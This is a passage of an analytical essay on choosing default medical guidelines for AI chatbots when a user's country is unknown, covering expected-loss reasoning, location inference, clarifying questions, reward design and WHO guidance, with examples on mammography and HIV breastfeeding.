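The developer could instead reward the model for asking where the user lives. Let *c* be the cost of the question to each user, in delay and annoyance, measured in the same units as the losses. Let *r* be the share who reply. Assume for now that those who reply get their home guideline and lose nothing more, while the others get the default with expected loss *E*. The average loss with asking is *c* + (1 − *r*)*E*, and without asking it is *E*. Asking is therefore better when

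$$c < rE$$

If 60% of users reply and the default is A's guideline in the first mix of users, asking is worthwhile as long as it adds a loss of no more than 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32 per user. In the second mix, where the best default is the compromise, the limit is 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8.

This is a simple case of a general rule that *Value of Information* (2026) takes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 decision theory, which says a question is worth asking only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the burden of asking. Manski applies the same reasoning to diagnostic tests, which can harm the patient. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) equates the value of full information with the expected regret of the best action available without it. In the first mix, if everyone replied, the value of asking would be the full 2.2, because the replies would make every home guideline available, including C's.

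The limit of 1.32 is probably too high. Bergamaschi and colleagues' results suggest that some loss remains after the user has named a country, because models do not follow all guidelines equally well. If the remaining loss averages 0.5 points, the limit drops to 0.6 × (2.2 − 0.5) = 1.02.

The gain from asking also depends on who replies, because users in A gain nothing from a question when the default is already A's guideline. If 70% of users in A reply, 40% in B and 30% in C, the overall reply rate is still 60%, but the gain is only 0.2 × 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.78. A developer therefore needs to know the reply rate in each country, since the overall rate could be misleading.

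There are also reasons to ask. An app that remembers the user's country needs to ask only once and can use the answer for every later location-sensitive question. The model can also ask selectively. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates the value of a question before asking it. On household planning tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, with about a fifth as many questions.

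Their assistant also inferred that asking first is not always efficient if users can easily correct it afterwards. Medical answers are easy to correct only if they state whose guideline they follow. A woman in Manchester who is told "you should start now" instead of "In the United States, screening starts at 40" can't tell from the answer that it follows another country's guideline.

### What the numbers take for granted

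A loss of 6 in B may not be exactly twice as bad as a loss of 3 in A. Some comparisons are easy. For example, a death from rabies is plainly worse than a few unnecessary injections. Others are harder, because how much a woman in Bristol loses by following American statin advice depends on the same values that guideline panels disagree about.

Large errors often don't change the ranking. In the first mix, for example, A's guideline beats the compromise until its loss in C exceeds 18, nearly double the assumed 10. If the values are disputed, a developer can repeat the calculation with each panel's values and check whether the same default wins. If it doesn't, the choice depends on who has the right to set the losses, which the calculation can't determine. Any reward that ranks the conflicting answers favours some countries' users over others, so developers make this comparison even if they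 don't put numbers on the losses.

Expected loss also gives a point of harm the same weight for every user. It reflects how much is at stake for each person, so it can favor a default that most people don't prefer. In Sunstein's example, if 55% of people slightly prefer one default and 45% strongly prefer another, the second is probably better.

One could also give more weight to people in greater need, such as users in C who have no doctor to consult. If a wrong answer does more damage where no doctor will catch it, its loss should already be larger, and adding a weight for the same reason would count that damage twice. Any further weight rests on the moral view that helping the worse off matters more. In the first mix, the compromise becomes a better choice than A's guideline once a point of loss in C counts a little more than twice as much as a point elsewhere.

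The choice of default can also change the user shares. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that developers repeatedly retrain on data from their current users. When training minimises the average loss, users in a group that the system serves badly tend to leave, so the group's share of the data shrinks and the next version serves it worse. In one simulation, two groups started at equal size with similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared.

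The same could happen here. An app might start with user shares of 50/30/20 in A, B and C and silently default to A's guideline, the worst choice for that mix. Dissatisfied users in B and C leave until the shares are 70/20/10. When the developer then does the calculation, A's guideline comes out best. The simulation assumes that users notice bad service, but patients may not notice advice that is wrong but plausible, so the effect could be weaker in medicine. Either way, the developer can easily avoid the problem by using the shares of the population that the service is meant to reach, counting only people whose messages leave their country unclear.

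Even with the right user shares, minimizing expected loss can place a large loss on users in a small country. In the first mix, choosing A's guideline over the compromise lowers the loss for each user in A by 3 points and raises it for each user in C by 7. People in C could fairly complain that they bear the largest loss because there are few of them. They would have the same complaint about later questions, since the user shares stay much the same.

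Minimising the worst loss answers their complaint, and Hashimoto and colleagues connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off group. Taken strictly, though, it lets a very small group determine the default for everyone. If 99.9% of users lived in A and the rest in C, it would still choose the compromise, making 999 people 3 points worse off each to make one person 7 points better off. Hashimoto and colleagues' own method is less extreme. It minimises the worst average loss over all mixes of users within a certain distance of the observed mix, which protects any group above a chosen size even if the developer cannot tell who belongs to it.

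Manski offers a different way to limit gross errors. He shows that a planner who minimises regret when choosing between two treatments under uncertainty will always give some patients one and some the other. Assigning guidelines at random would not help users in C, however, because any mixture of A's and B's guidelines would give them an average loss of at least 4, which is more than the compromise gives them.

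A developer could also set a limit on the loss to users in any one system, then choose the default with the lowest expected loss among those within the limit. With a limit of 5, A's guideline is ruled out and the compromise is the best choice under both mixes, though in the first mix its expected loss is 0.8 points per user higher than that of A's guideline. With a limit of 10, A's guideline is allowed and is the best choice in the first mix.

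## Inferring or asking where the user is

Even when users don't name their country, their messages often contain clues to it, which each country's share of users doesn't reflect. A model can infer the country from those clues or ask the user. If either works, the model can follow their country's guideline and doesn't need a default for that conversation.

### What the clues in a message establish

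When Bergamaschi and colleagues compared guideline editions, they told their language model to ignore differences that don't affect treatment. Their examples included two names for one drug (acetaminophen and paracetamol), two spellings of one operation (appendectomy and appendicectomy) and two units for one blood test (mg/dL and mmol/L). These same differences are useful clues to where a writer comes from.

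| Clue | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Language: Japanese | Very probably Japan | Japanese speakers abroad |
| Spelling: "oestrogen" | Probably not the United States | Britain, Ireland, India, Australia and others |
| Drug name: "paracetamol" | Probably not the United States | Most other countries |
| Units: blood sugar in mg/dL | Probably not Britain | The United States, India, Japan and others |
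| Emergency number: 999 | Probably Britain | Ireland and Hong Kong, among others |
| Insurer: "Medicare" | A particular health system | The United States and Australia both have a Medicare |
| Prices: rupees | Probably South Asia | India, Pakistan, Nepal or Sri Lanka |

Developers rely on language partly because it is the only clue to a user's location that every message contains, but it is often a poor clue. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

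Language, spelling and drug names reflect where people learned to write about their health, which may not be where they live now. A nurse who trained in Leeds may still write "paracetamol" after ten years in Boston. The insurers and prices a user mentions are better evidence of their current health system. Someone who asks whether Medicaid covers a drug almost certainly depends on the American system.

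Bayes' rule gives the weight of a clue. If *P(h)* is the probability that a user lives in country *h* before the model considers the clue, the probability afterwards is

$$P(h \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{clue} \mid h)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{clue} \mid k)}$$

Suppose an app has users in only three countries, and one of them mentions taking paracetamol. The figures here are invented.

| Country | Probability before | Chance that a user there writes "paracetamol" | Product | Probability after |
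|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 0.02 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Britain | 20% | 0.95 | 0.190 | 40% |
| India | 30% | 0.90 | 0.270 | 57% |

The word makes the United States very unlikely but does little to distinguish Britain from India. The odds favoured India over Britain by three to two before the clue, and they barely change because people in both countries use the word about equally often.

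Suppose the user also gives a second clue, a blood sugar reading in mg/dL, as 98% of Americans, 3% of Britons and 95% of Indians would. The probability that the user is in India rises to 94%. Neither clue identifies India alone, but the first makes the United States unlikely and the second makes Britain unlikely. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each country. "Paracetamol" and "oestrogen" would not be, because the same people tend to write both, so a model that counted them separately would become too confident.

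The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If 90% of the app's users were in the United States, 7% in Britain and 3% in India, a user who wrote "paracetamol" would still have a 16% chance of being in the United States, perhaps as an immigrant or a visitor.

The new probabilities replace user shares in the expected loss, so a less likely country can still determine the answer. If the message is about a dog bite, even a 5% chance that the bite happened in India is reason enough to mention rabies vaccine.

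### One set of symptoms in six languages

Models already infer a user's country without being told to. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) described the same patient to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient was 38 and had a two-week headache that painkillers didn't relieve, worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms can come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. The model rated their severity out of 10 and chose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

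Wong wrote the prompts by hand in each language and ran each one 30 times, first without a location and then with a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
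| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, but it never recommended the emergency room in Hindi or Japanese unless the prompt mentioned the United States. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the emergency-room rate fell from 30% to 6.7%, and with Mumbai it fell to zero.

Wong also tested whether the model had misunderstood the Japanese prompt by having it translate the prompt into English and then assess the translation. The model recommended the emergency room in 36.7% of these runs, close to the rate for the original English prompt, so nothing important was missing from the Japanese version.

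Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. The Tokyo and Mumbai results support this, because the advice changed while the language stayed the same. But inferred location can't be the whole explanation, because the advice still differed across the six languages once the prompt stated the United States, with rates ranging from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. It is also unclear which country would explain why Arabic matched English at 30%.

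The experiment covered one model and one set of symptoms. Thirty runs are enough to separate English from Japanese, but not Spanish from either. Repeating one prompt measures only the model's randomness, so a differently worded Hindi prompt might have given another result. Neither doctors nor independent native speakers checked the prompts, and the model's instructions were always in English. Language made little difference in Bazerbachi and colleagues' imaging cases.

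If the model treats language as location, it may serve a Japanese speaker in Tokyo well, but it harms people whose language and country don't match, such as immigrants, expatriates and tourists. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco would never get the emergency-room advice that the same model gives in 73% of runs when it knows the patient is in the United States. An English speaker in Tokyo would get it in 30% of runs instead of 6.7%. A bilingual person's advice would depend on which language they typed in.

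Wong had no doctors' answers for comparison, so the experiment can't show which advice was medically right. But someone who goes to the emergency room unnecessarily loses time and perhaps a lot of money, while someone with rising pressure in the skull who waits for an appointment could lose their sight. On these figures, the Hindi speaker in San Francisco is at greater risk.

Rubrics could strengthen a model's tendency to infer a user's country from their language. If Indian physicians write the criteria for all the Hindi questions and American physicians write the criteria for the English ones, training will reward that inference. Developers can avoid this by including Hindi questions from people who say they live in California, with criteria based on American guidance.

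### Knowing the country does not supply its guideline

A model that correctly infers the user's location may still fail to follow that region's guidance. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' 731 pairs of regional cases, Gemini models did worse on the international versions even though the prompt stated the country. The researchers also tried adding web search and, separately, the matching edition of the reference work. The table shows how often the answers fully followed the right region's guidance. Some figures are calculated from the researchers' reported averages.

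| Help given to the model | US versions | International versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Country and web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| Country and matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

Web search added 4.2 points on the international cases, compared with 18.9 for the matching edition, and slightly lowered the American scores. It narrowed the gap between the two groups almost as much as the matching edition did, but more than a third of the international answers still fell short. The models searched only once per case and read the top two results, which sometimes came from American or outdated sources.

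Nearly a quarter of the international answers were wrong even with the right guideline in the prompt. One reason is that a full guideline covers many kinds of patients, and the model has to find the rule that applies to the patient in question. On the researchers' main set of American cases, the strongest model followed the guidance 92.4% of the time when it had the whole document and 96.2% when it had only the relevant part. A developer who knows the user's country should therefore supply only the relevant passage if possible.

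Every case depends on a point where the editions disagree, so these percentages don't estimate how often a British user gets correct advice. Gemini models wrote and graded the cases, and no physicians checked the grading of the regional ones.

Chatbots also need to know the local guideline for bowel cancer screening. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* found that the G7 countries differ on the starting age and the choice of test, even though their panels draw on the same international evidence. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) submitted 54 invented cases to ChatGPT-4.5 from Canada, Italy, Romania and Britain on the same day in April 2025. They compared its advice with each country's guidelines or, where these had gaps, with the judgement of local surgeons.

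The share of fully correct answers was 63% in Italy, 56% in Britain, 50% in Canada and 41% in Romania. Asking in Italian or Romanian instead of English made almost no difference. In one case, the model advised yearly screening for a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed, but the guidelines recommended screening every three years.

The ranking of countries is hard to interpret. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors*, a review that covers the same experiment, reports that none of the answers for Romania were outright incorrect, compared with 13% for Britain. Romania's low score came entirely from partly correct answers. Romania and Italy also lacked detailed national guidance on managing polyps and on follow-up after a test. For some questions, then, a model can have no national guideline to follow even when the user's exact location is known.

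Chatbots have trouble even with simple local facts. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which researchers simulated suicidal users. Most of the apps gave American emergency numbers when the location was unknown, and only just over half gave the correct number after the researchers supplied the location. An evidence review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that the test covered 29 apps and that none gave an adequate response overall. Finding an emergency number requires no clinical judgement, so complicated guidelines can't be the only reason models fail to use a location.

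Rubric writers should award points for the local threshold, drug or dose, because a criterion such as "refers to the user's GP" would also reward an answer that sounds British but follows an American guideline.

### When to ask

Before deciding whether to ask where the user is, the model should check whether the guidelines of the plausible countries differ. If the person who wrote "paracetamol" wants to know how it lowers a fever, the answer is the same in Britain and India, so there is no reason to ask. If the person is worried about a dog bite, the guidelines differ, so the model should ask which country the bite happened in, which may not be the country where the person lives.

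The value of asking also depends on how many users reply, which varies with how the model asks. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, watched people in the United States discuss their own health questions with experimental chatbots. In the first study, nine of ten participants answered at least one clarifying question when the chatbot gave its answer first. All ten did when the chatbot asked several questions before answering, and eight preferred that version.

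In the second study, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. The chatbot's replies were longer, with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Some participants didn't notice the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. If the reply rate fell from 60% to 10% for the first mix of users in the earlier three-health-system example, the largest acceptable loss from asking would fall from 1.32 points to 0.22.

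Sayres and colleagues then put the chatbot's questions in a separate column beside its current answer. In a comparison with 130 people, this chatbot asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for an ordinary Gemini model. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which they would use next time. They were volunteers who had agreed to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot, so ordinary users might well reply less often.

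Other research suggests that asking users a short question about their country would work fairly well. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, cites findings that specific questions engage more users, and that people who post questions online are very likely to answer when someone asks what they meant. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used a chatbot to search clinical data. The chatbot asked for clarification after about a quarter of the questions they wrote themselves, and two of its requests went unanswered because the session ended. The professionals responded less often to its optional suggestions for further questions, taking up 60 of 183.

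Replies can also be wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people who were asked about a product they were looking for answered correctly 73% of the time, answered wrongly 17%, and were unsure the rest of the time. Most people know which country they are in, so errors should be rarer here, but travellers may not know which country's guideline applies to them.

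Asking questions can also make users check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the task description, such as a budget or a deadline. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the task that a question had covered.

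If the same happens in medicine, asking for the country could backfire. Suppose a chatbot asks a woman where she lives, she says Leeds, and it tells her to start mammograms now without using her answer. She can reasonably assume the advice takes her location into account, so she may be less likely to check it than if the chatbot had never asked. The participants weren't making medical decisions, and people may be more careful about their health than about a lock. Still, a developer should make sure a model can use the reply before training it to ask.

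In an emergency, the model should give advice before asking where the user is. A man with crushing chest pain needs to call an ambulance, and if the model asks for his location instead of telling him to call, he may never see the question. The model can tell him to call his local emergency number and list the numbers for the most likely countries. Anyone bitten by a dog should wash the wound at once, so the model can say that first and then ask where the bite happened.

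OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* tells people in the United States to call or text 988 and has a separate instruction for everyone else, so nobody in a crisis has to answer a question before getting help.

### How to reward a useful question

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, developed a reward for asking. They took complete questions, had a language model remove important details, and listed the missing details as a rubric. While the model under training is still gathering information, each of its turns earns a score:

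| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and asking another question loses 2. Training a small open model this way made its answers more accurate and its questions better targeted.

If the mammogram question lacks only the user's country, asking for it earns the full point, and asking about allergies loses 0.8. But Zhao and colleagues' training questions always contained something to ask about or a false claim to correct. A model trained only on questions that lack a country could learn to ask every user where they live.

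Developers can prevent this by adding questions that need no clarification. Suppose they use the same scores and give 1 point for correctly answering such a question at once. When the country matters, asking and then answering correctly earns 2 points in total, while answering too early loses 2, a difference of 4. When it doesn't matter, a needless question costs 0.8. If *q* is the probability that the answer depends on the country, asking has the higher expected reward when

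$$4q > 0.8(1-q)$$

which means whenever *q* is above one in six. To raise that threshold to one in two, the developer would have to increase the penalty for a needless question from 0.8 to 4.

This calculation applies to training that uses the raw scores. Under GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues use, changing the points may have little effect, as with the mammogram criteria. The mix of training questions then matters more. If the country affects the answer to most of the screening questions but few of the questions about side effects, the model can learn to ask where the user is when the question is about screening but not when it is about side effects.

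In a rubric like HealthBench's, one criterion could give 5 points to an answer that asks for the user's country or names the country whose guideline it follows. Another could deduct 4 points for asking for a location that the user has already given or that would not change the advice. For emergencies, a third could deduct 8 points if the answer withholds urgent advice until the user replies.

An automated grader may not know whether the user's location would change the advice, so the rubric writer should decide this for each question in advance. Two benchmarks set similar conditions on asking questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalises questions that don't help distinguish between the things a user might mean. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) calls for asking about the country only if it is unspecified and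 crucial, in its instructions for generating conversations between doctors and patients.

A rubric that scores only one reply can reward a model for asking where the user is, but it can't score the advice the model gives after the user answers. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by having a second model play the user and reveal only the details that the first model asks for. A developer could have the simulated woman reply "Leeds" in some conversations and "Chicago" in others, then mark the final advice against the NHS or USPSTF ages accordingly. In some conversations she should ignore the question, because real users often do. The rubric for those conversations still needs a default guideline, because the model has to answer without being told her country.

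### The privacy objection to inference

In Wong's experiment, the model's explanations of its advice never mentioned location. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco could read the whole explanation without learning that the model might have treated her as a patient in India.

Silent inference also takes away some of a person's control over what they disclose. A migrant, or a woman asking about abortion where it is illegal, may have left out their country on purpose. If an app guesses the country from their wording and stores it with the health question, it creates a sensitive record containing information they never knowingly provided.

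The objection is weaker when a model uses a clue only to write its reply. Users know that the language they write in is visible to the model, which needs it to answer them at all. A model that ignored the clues would fall back on its default, which isn't neutral either, and someone who mentioned a price in rupees might get American advice for no good reason.

If the model states its assumption, for example "I'm assuming you're in India because you mentioned rupees", the user can see the guess and correct it in a few words. A rubric can give points for stating the guess and deduct them when an answer relies on an unstated one.

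Asking lets users choose what to reveal, but their reply is a more reliable record of where they live than a guess. The model should therefore ask only for what it needs, usually the country rather than the town. If users would rather not say, the model should still answer, using the default guideline and naming its source.

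## World Health Organization guidance as a global baseline

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes many guidelines meant for the whole world, which makes them an obvious default when a model doesn't know the user's country. But most of them are advice to governments and health services, which limits how much a rubric writer can take from them.

### How the WHO makes a guideline

The *Handbook for Guideline Development* (WHO, 2014) describes how WHO produces guidelines. The process usually begins when a government, a WHO country office or an outside expert asks for guidance. A steering group of WHO staff drafts the scope and works with a panel of outside experts to write questions that specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. A separate team reviews the studies and rates the certainty of the evidence, normally with GRADE. The panel then weighs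 benefits against harms, considers cost, fairness and feasibility, and writes the recommendations. Outside reviewers comment on the draft. A standard guideline takes 9 to 24 months.

The Guidelines Review Committee, which the WHO set up in 2007, must approve both the plan for a guideline and the finished document. It checks whether the panel followed the required method but leaves the medical content to the panel. WHO rules also forbid commercial funding for guidelines and require outside contributors to declare their interests before they start.

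A recent example is the HIV guideline *WHO updated recommendations on HIV clinical management* (WHO, 2025). The panel and its two co-chairs, 29 people working in 20 countries, considered ten questions in ten online sessions in February 2025. More than two-thirds of the 29 worked in Africa, Asia or Latin America. A recommendation needed 70% of the votes, but the panel reached consensus on all of them. WHO (2026) announced the recommendations on 7 January 2026, more than ten months after the last session.

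The guideline is "primarily intended for use by national HIV programme managers". It lists clinicians and people with HIV among others who may find it useful. The handbook allows guidelines for patients, but the usual reader is someone who runs a health service and decides what it offers.

The WHO expects countries to adapt its guidelines. One of the handbook's principles is that "Recommendations can be implemented in, and adapted to, local settings and contexts." The handbook gives national or subnational groups the main responsibility for implementing guidelines. The WHO page for its guideline on childhood obesity calls the recommendations "adoptable and adaptable". WHO's *Strengthening countries’ capacities to adopt and adapt evidence-based guidelines*, a handbook for governments, warns that translating a guideline is not enough, because it also has to fit the country's resources and how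 its services work.

Countries adapt WHO guidelines to very different degrees. Some that lack the staff or money to write their own adopt the WHO's without changes, so a WHO default matches the national guideline for people who live there. Others replace drugs that their pharmacies don't stock or drop recommendations they can't afford. For residents of those countries, a rubric based on the WHO's original text omits the local adaptation that the WHO expects.

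### The argument for a WHO default

The argument for using WHO guidance as the default has four premises:

1. The WHO speaks for nearly every country.
2. It doesn't belong to any one health system.
3. Its methods are public, so anyone can check them.
4. Its advice is feasible where money, staff and equipment are scarce.

If all four are true, a user whose country is unknown has more reason to accept WHO guidance than a foreign government's guideline.

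Nearly every country is a member of the WHO, but expert panels write its recommendations, and governments don't vote on each one. "Speaks for" here therefore means that the WHO has a mandate from its members and draws experts from many of them. The large exception to this membership is the United States, which left after President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025. Experts based there still take part. The HIV panel met a month after the order, and one of its co-chairs and its methodologist worked at American universities. The withdrawal doesn't make the panel's medical reasoning worse, but American users can no longer be told that their government belongs to the WHO.

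The WHO also lost its largest government funder in the withdrawal, which could mean fewer new guidelines and slower updates. Other donors pay for some of the guideline work. The Gates Foundation and Unitaid, an international health agency, funded the HIV guideline, and the Gates Foundation also supported the handbook. Donors who fund particular guidelines influence which questions the WHO can answer, even if they have no say in the recommendations.

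The easiest premise to accept is that WHO guidance is independent of any one health system. A WHO recommendation doesn't determine what American insurers must cover, and it doesn't have to match the ages at which the NHS invites women for screening. But WHO guidance still reflects particular priorities, as in the HIV guideline, which takes what the WHO calls a public health approach. This approach favours standard, simple treatment that a programme can provide to millions of people. A specialist treating one patient, with many drugs available, might reasonably choose differently.

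The WHO's methods are public, so critics can find weaknesses in them. The HIV guideline lists 13 recommendations. Seven are strong, at least for the preferred drug, and three of those seven rest on evidence of low or very low certainty. Two of the three concern breastfeeding. The problem is familiar enough that the WHO has added a chapter to its handbook on strong recommendations when the evidence is of low quality. We can't tell from one guideline how common this is across the WHO's work, but a rubric writer shouldn't assume that a strong WHO recommendation is based on good trials.

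Publishing the method doesn't guarantee that everyone can use it. When the WHO updated its guideline on HIV testing, some participants lacked the GRADE training they needed to contribute fully. The panel also gave a lot of weight to factors for which the evidence reviews had found little or no evidence.

Feasibility is a strength of WHO guidance. The handbook notes that the WHO rarely adopts other organisations' guidelines, because few of them suit low- and middle-income countries or come from panels with members from all the relevant regions. HIFA's *WHO guidance for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, a post on a global health forum, likewise warns that lung disease guidelines from elsewhere can be scientifically sound but hard to apply in poorer settings. The WHO also considers prices, and the drugs it recommends for protecting babies from HIV cost one or two dollars a month.

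An answer that is feasible everywhere may not be the best one available to a particular user. In 2019, the WHO's reviewers found no significant difference between three HIV drugs of the same type, and the high price of one, darunavir, was a barrier to making it the preferred choice. It became the preferred choice in 2025, after new trials and cheaper generic versions. Until then, the price would have mattered much less to a well-insured patient in Boston than to a ministry buying the drug for a whole country. An app whose users mostly live in rich countries gains little from limiting its answers to what is feasible everywhere, and its users may miss out on better treatment.

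The argument also depends on a fifth premise, that a recommendation to a health ministry answers a patient's question. If the WHO advises programmes to use a certain drug first because it works best, that advice is also useful to someone about to start treatment. But when the recommendation depends on what a health service can afford or organise, a patient can't apply it without knowing which health service is meant.

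### Missing, old and divided advice

The WHO writes guidelines when someone asks for help with an unresolved problem, so its coverage is uneven. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* gives a rough picture of that coverage. Its benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. Preventive medicine accounts for 45% of the WHO recommendations, compared with about 10% of the whole collection. A developer who defaults to WHO guidelines will therefore find plenty of advice on preventing disease and much less on, for example, which patients need surgery.

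WHO guidelines also have no standard lifespan. Each guideline's authors choose its review date, and the department responsible is supposed to keep it current. Under the WHO's handbook, departments that doubt a recommendation is still valid should warn users, but a rubric writer can't assume that someone has checked a guideline just because it has no warning. The mammography paper from 2014, for example, is still on the WHO's website.

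Some WHO recommendations also differ by setting. The mammography paper, for example, gives different recommendations for richer and poorer countries. A rubric writer therefore has to know something about the user's country to tell which recommendation applies.

### A mother with HIV asks about breastfeeding

Suppose a pregnant woman writes that she has HIV and asks whether she should breastfeed, without saying where she lives. HIV can pass to a baby through breast milk, and formula removes that risk. But where diarrhoea, pneumonia and undernutrition kill many young children, babies who don't get breast milk are more likely to die of causes other than HIV. So for years, the safer choice depended heavily on the country.

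BIGG-REC, a database of guideline recommendations, records that in 2010 the WHO said national or subnational health authorities "should decide" whether services would mainly support breastfeeding together with HIV drugs or advise mothers to avoid breastfeeding altogether. A rubric writer looking for the WHO's answer to the woman's question would have found that it depended on what her health authorities had decided.

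The WHO's 2016 update advised mothers with HIV to breastfeed for at least 12 months, and for up to 24 months or longer if they wished, with full support for taking their medication. According to HIV Justice Academy's *WHO Guideline*, the update was meant for countries with high HIV prevalence and places where diarrhoea, pneumonia and undernutrition commonly kill children, neither of which describes Chicago or Manchester.

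American advice was the opposite. *Preventing HIV Transmission During Infant Feeding*, the US government's guidance, explains that formula and pasteurised donor milk used to be the only recommended options, because they were generally available and eliminated the risk of HIV transmission through breastfeeding. British guidelines also long favoured formula. A model that gave the American answer to a mother in rural Malawi could have put her baby at risk of fatal diarrhoea, while one that gave a mother in Chicago the WHO's advice for high-prevalence countries could have exposed her baby to HIV when safe formula was available.

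HIV treatment has since narrowed the gap. If the mother's viral load, the amount of virus in her blood, stays below 50 copies per millilitre, the WHO estimates the risk of transmission through breastfeeding at under 0.1% a month. Over a year, that would mean at most about 12 infections among 1,000 babies. Rare infections have occurred even at viral loads below 50, and no study has directly compared breastfeeding with formula among mothers whose treatment is working.

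The United States changed its guidelines on 31 January 2023 (The Well Project, *HIV Treatment Guidelines for Pregnant People and Their Infants*), and doctors there now discuss both options with the mother. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Update to Clinical Guidelines for Infant Feeding Supports Shared Decision Making* still points out that only formula or donor milk eliminates the risk. British guidelines began to shift before 2023 and now take a similar approach.

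The WHO followed with its 2025 guideline, which it announced in January 2026. The WHO now says services in countries that recommend formula should offer mothers the choice of breastfeeding if they are on treatment and have a suppressed viral load. This is a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. The panel saw no justification for denying these mothers an option the WHO recommends elsewhere. A WHO default would therefore have been nearly three years behind the American guideline on this question.

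| Mother's situation | Country that promotes breastfeeding (WHO) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On treatment, virus suppressed | Breastfeed for at least 12 months | Her choice, after counselling |
| Virus not suppressed | Start or restart treatment and give the baby preventive drugs while breastfeeding | Formula or donor milk |

For a mother with HIV whose viral load is suppressed, a WHO default now gives the usable answer that breastfeeding is a reasonable option, with a small risk that formula would avoid. If her virus is not suppressed, the answer still depends on the country. The Hospitalist reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics advises against breastfeeding in that case, while for countries that promote breastfeeding, the WHO advises protecting the baby with drugs until the mother's treatment works.

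The most useful criterion would therefore reward asking whether she is on treatment and what her latest viral load was. Other criteria could add points for explaining both options and deduct points for claiming that breastfeeding carries no risk or that no mother with HIV should ever do it. The answer should also suggest that she talk to her HIV clinic before deciding. The WHO mentions reports of places that have criminalised breastfeeding by women with HIV, so medically sound advice could still get her into legal trouble.

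Rubric writers also need to check which version of the WHO's advice they are using. BIGG-REC marks the 2010 recommendation as retired, but the WHO also included it in guidelines from 2013 and 2016, which are easy to find. A criterion that names the year as well as the organisation is easier to correct when the advice changes.

### What the WHO default tells the 43-year-old

The woman who asked about mammograms would get less help, because the WHO's recommendations for women in their forties concern screening programmes rather than individual women.

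A rubric writer could still turn them into the criterion "says that screening starts at 50". With the points from the earlier example, the answer with the English starting age would score 1.0 and the one with the American age 0.4. The WHO default would then have the same effect as an English default. If the woman lives in Chicago, she could miss four mammograms that the USPSTF recommends before she turns 50. If she lives in a country with a weak health system, she might wait for a screening invitation and never receive one.

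A criterion more faithful to the WHO's text would be "explains that the WHO does not recommend organised screening for women in their forties outside research, and that the starting age depends on the country". Neither of the two original answers meets it, so both would score 0.4 and the reward would no longer favour either age. However, the woman still wouldn't know whether to book a mammogram.

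The WHO's starting age of 50 for breast cancer screening is at the late end of the range, above the American 40 and the European 45, so it is not a compromise between the national positions. A developer who chooses the WHO guideline because it seems neutral is still choosing less screening for women in their forties.

### How well models know WHO guidelines

A WHO default is easier to apply if models have learned what the WHO recommends. CPGBench, which appeared in March 2026, tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. For each guideline recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it. The tested models then had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. In a separate test, they received only the part of the conversation before the doctor's advice and had to write the next reply.

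| Task | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the recommendation | 71.1% | 89.6% |
| Name the guideline | 3.6% | 29.7% |
| Give the recommended advice | 21.8% | 63.2% |

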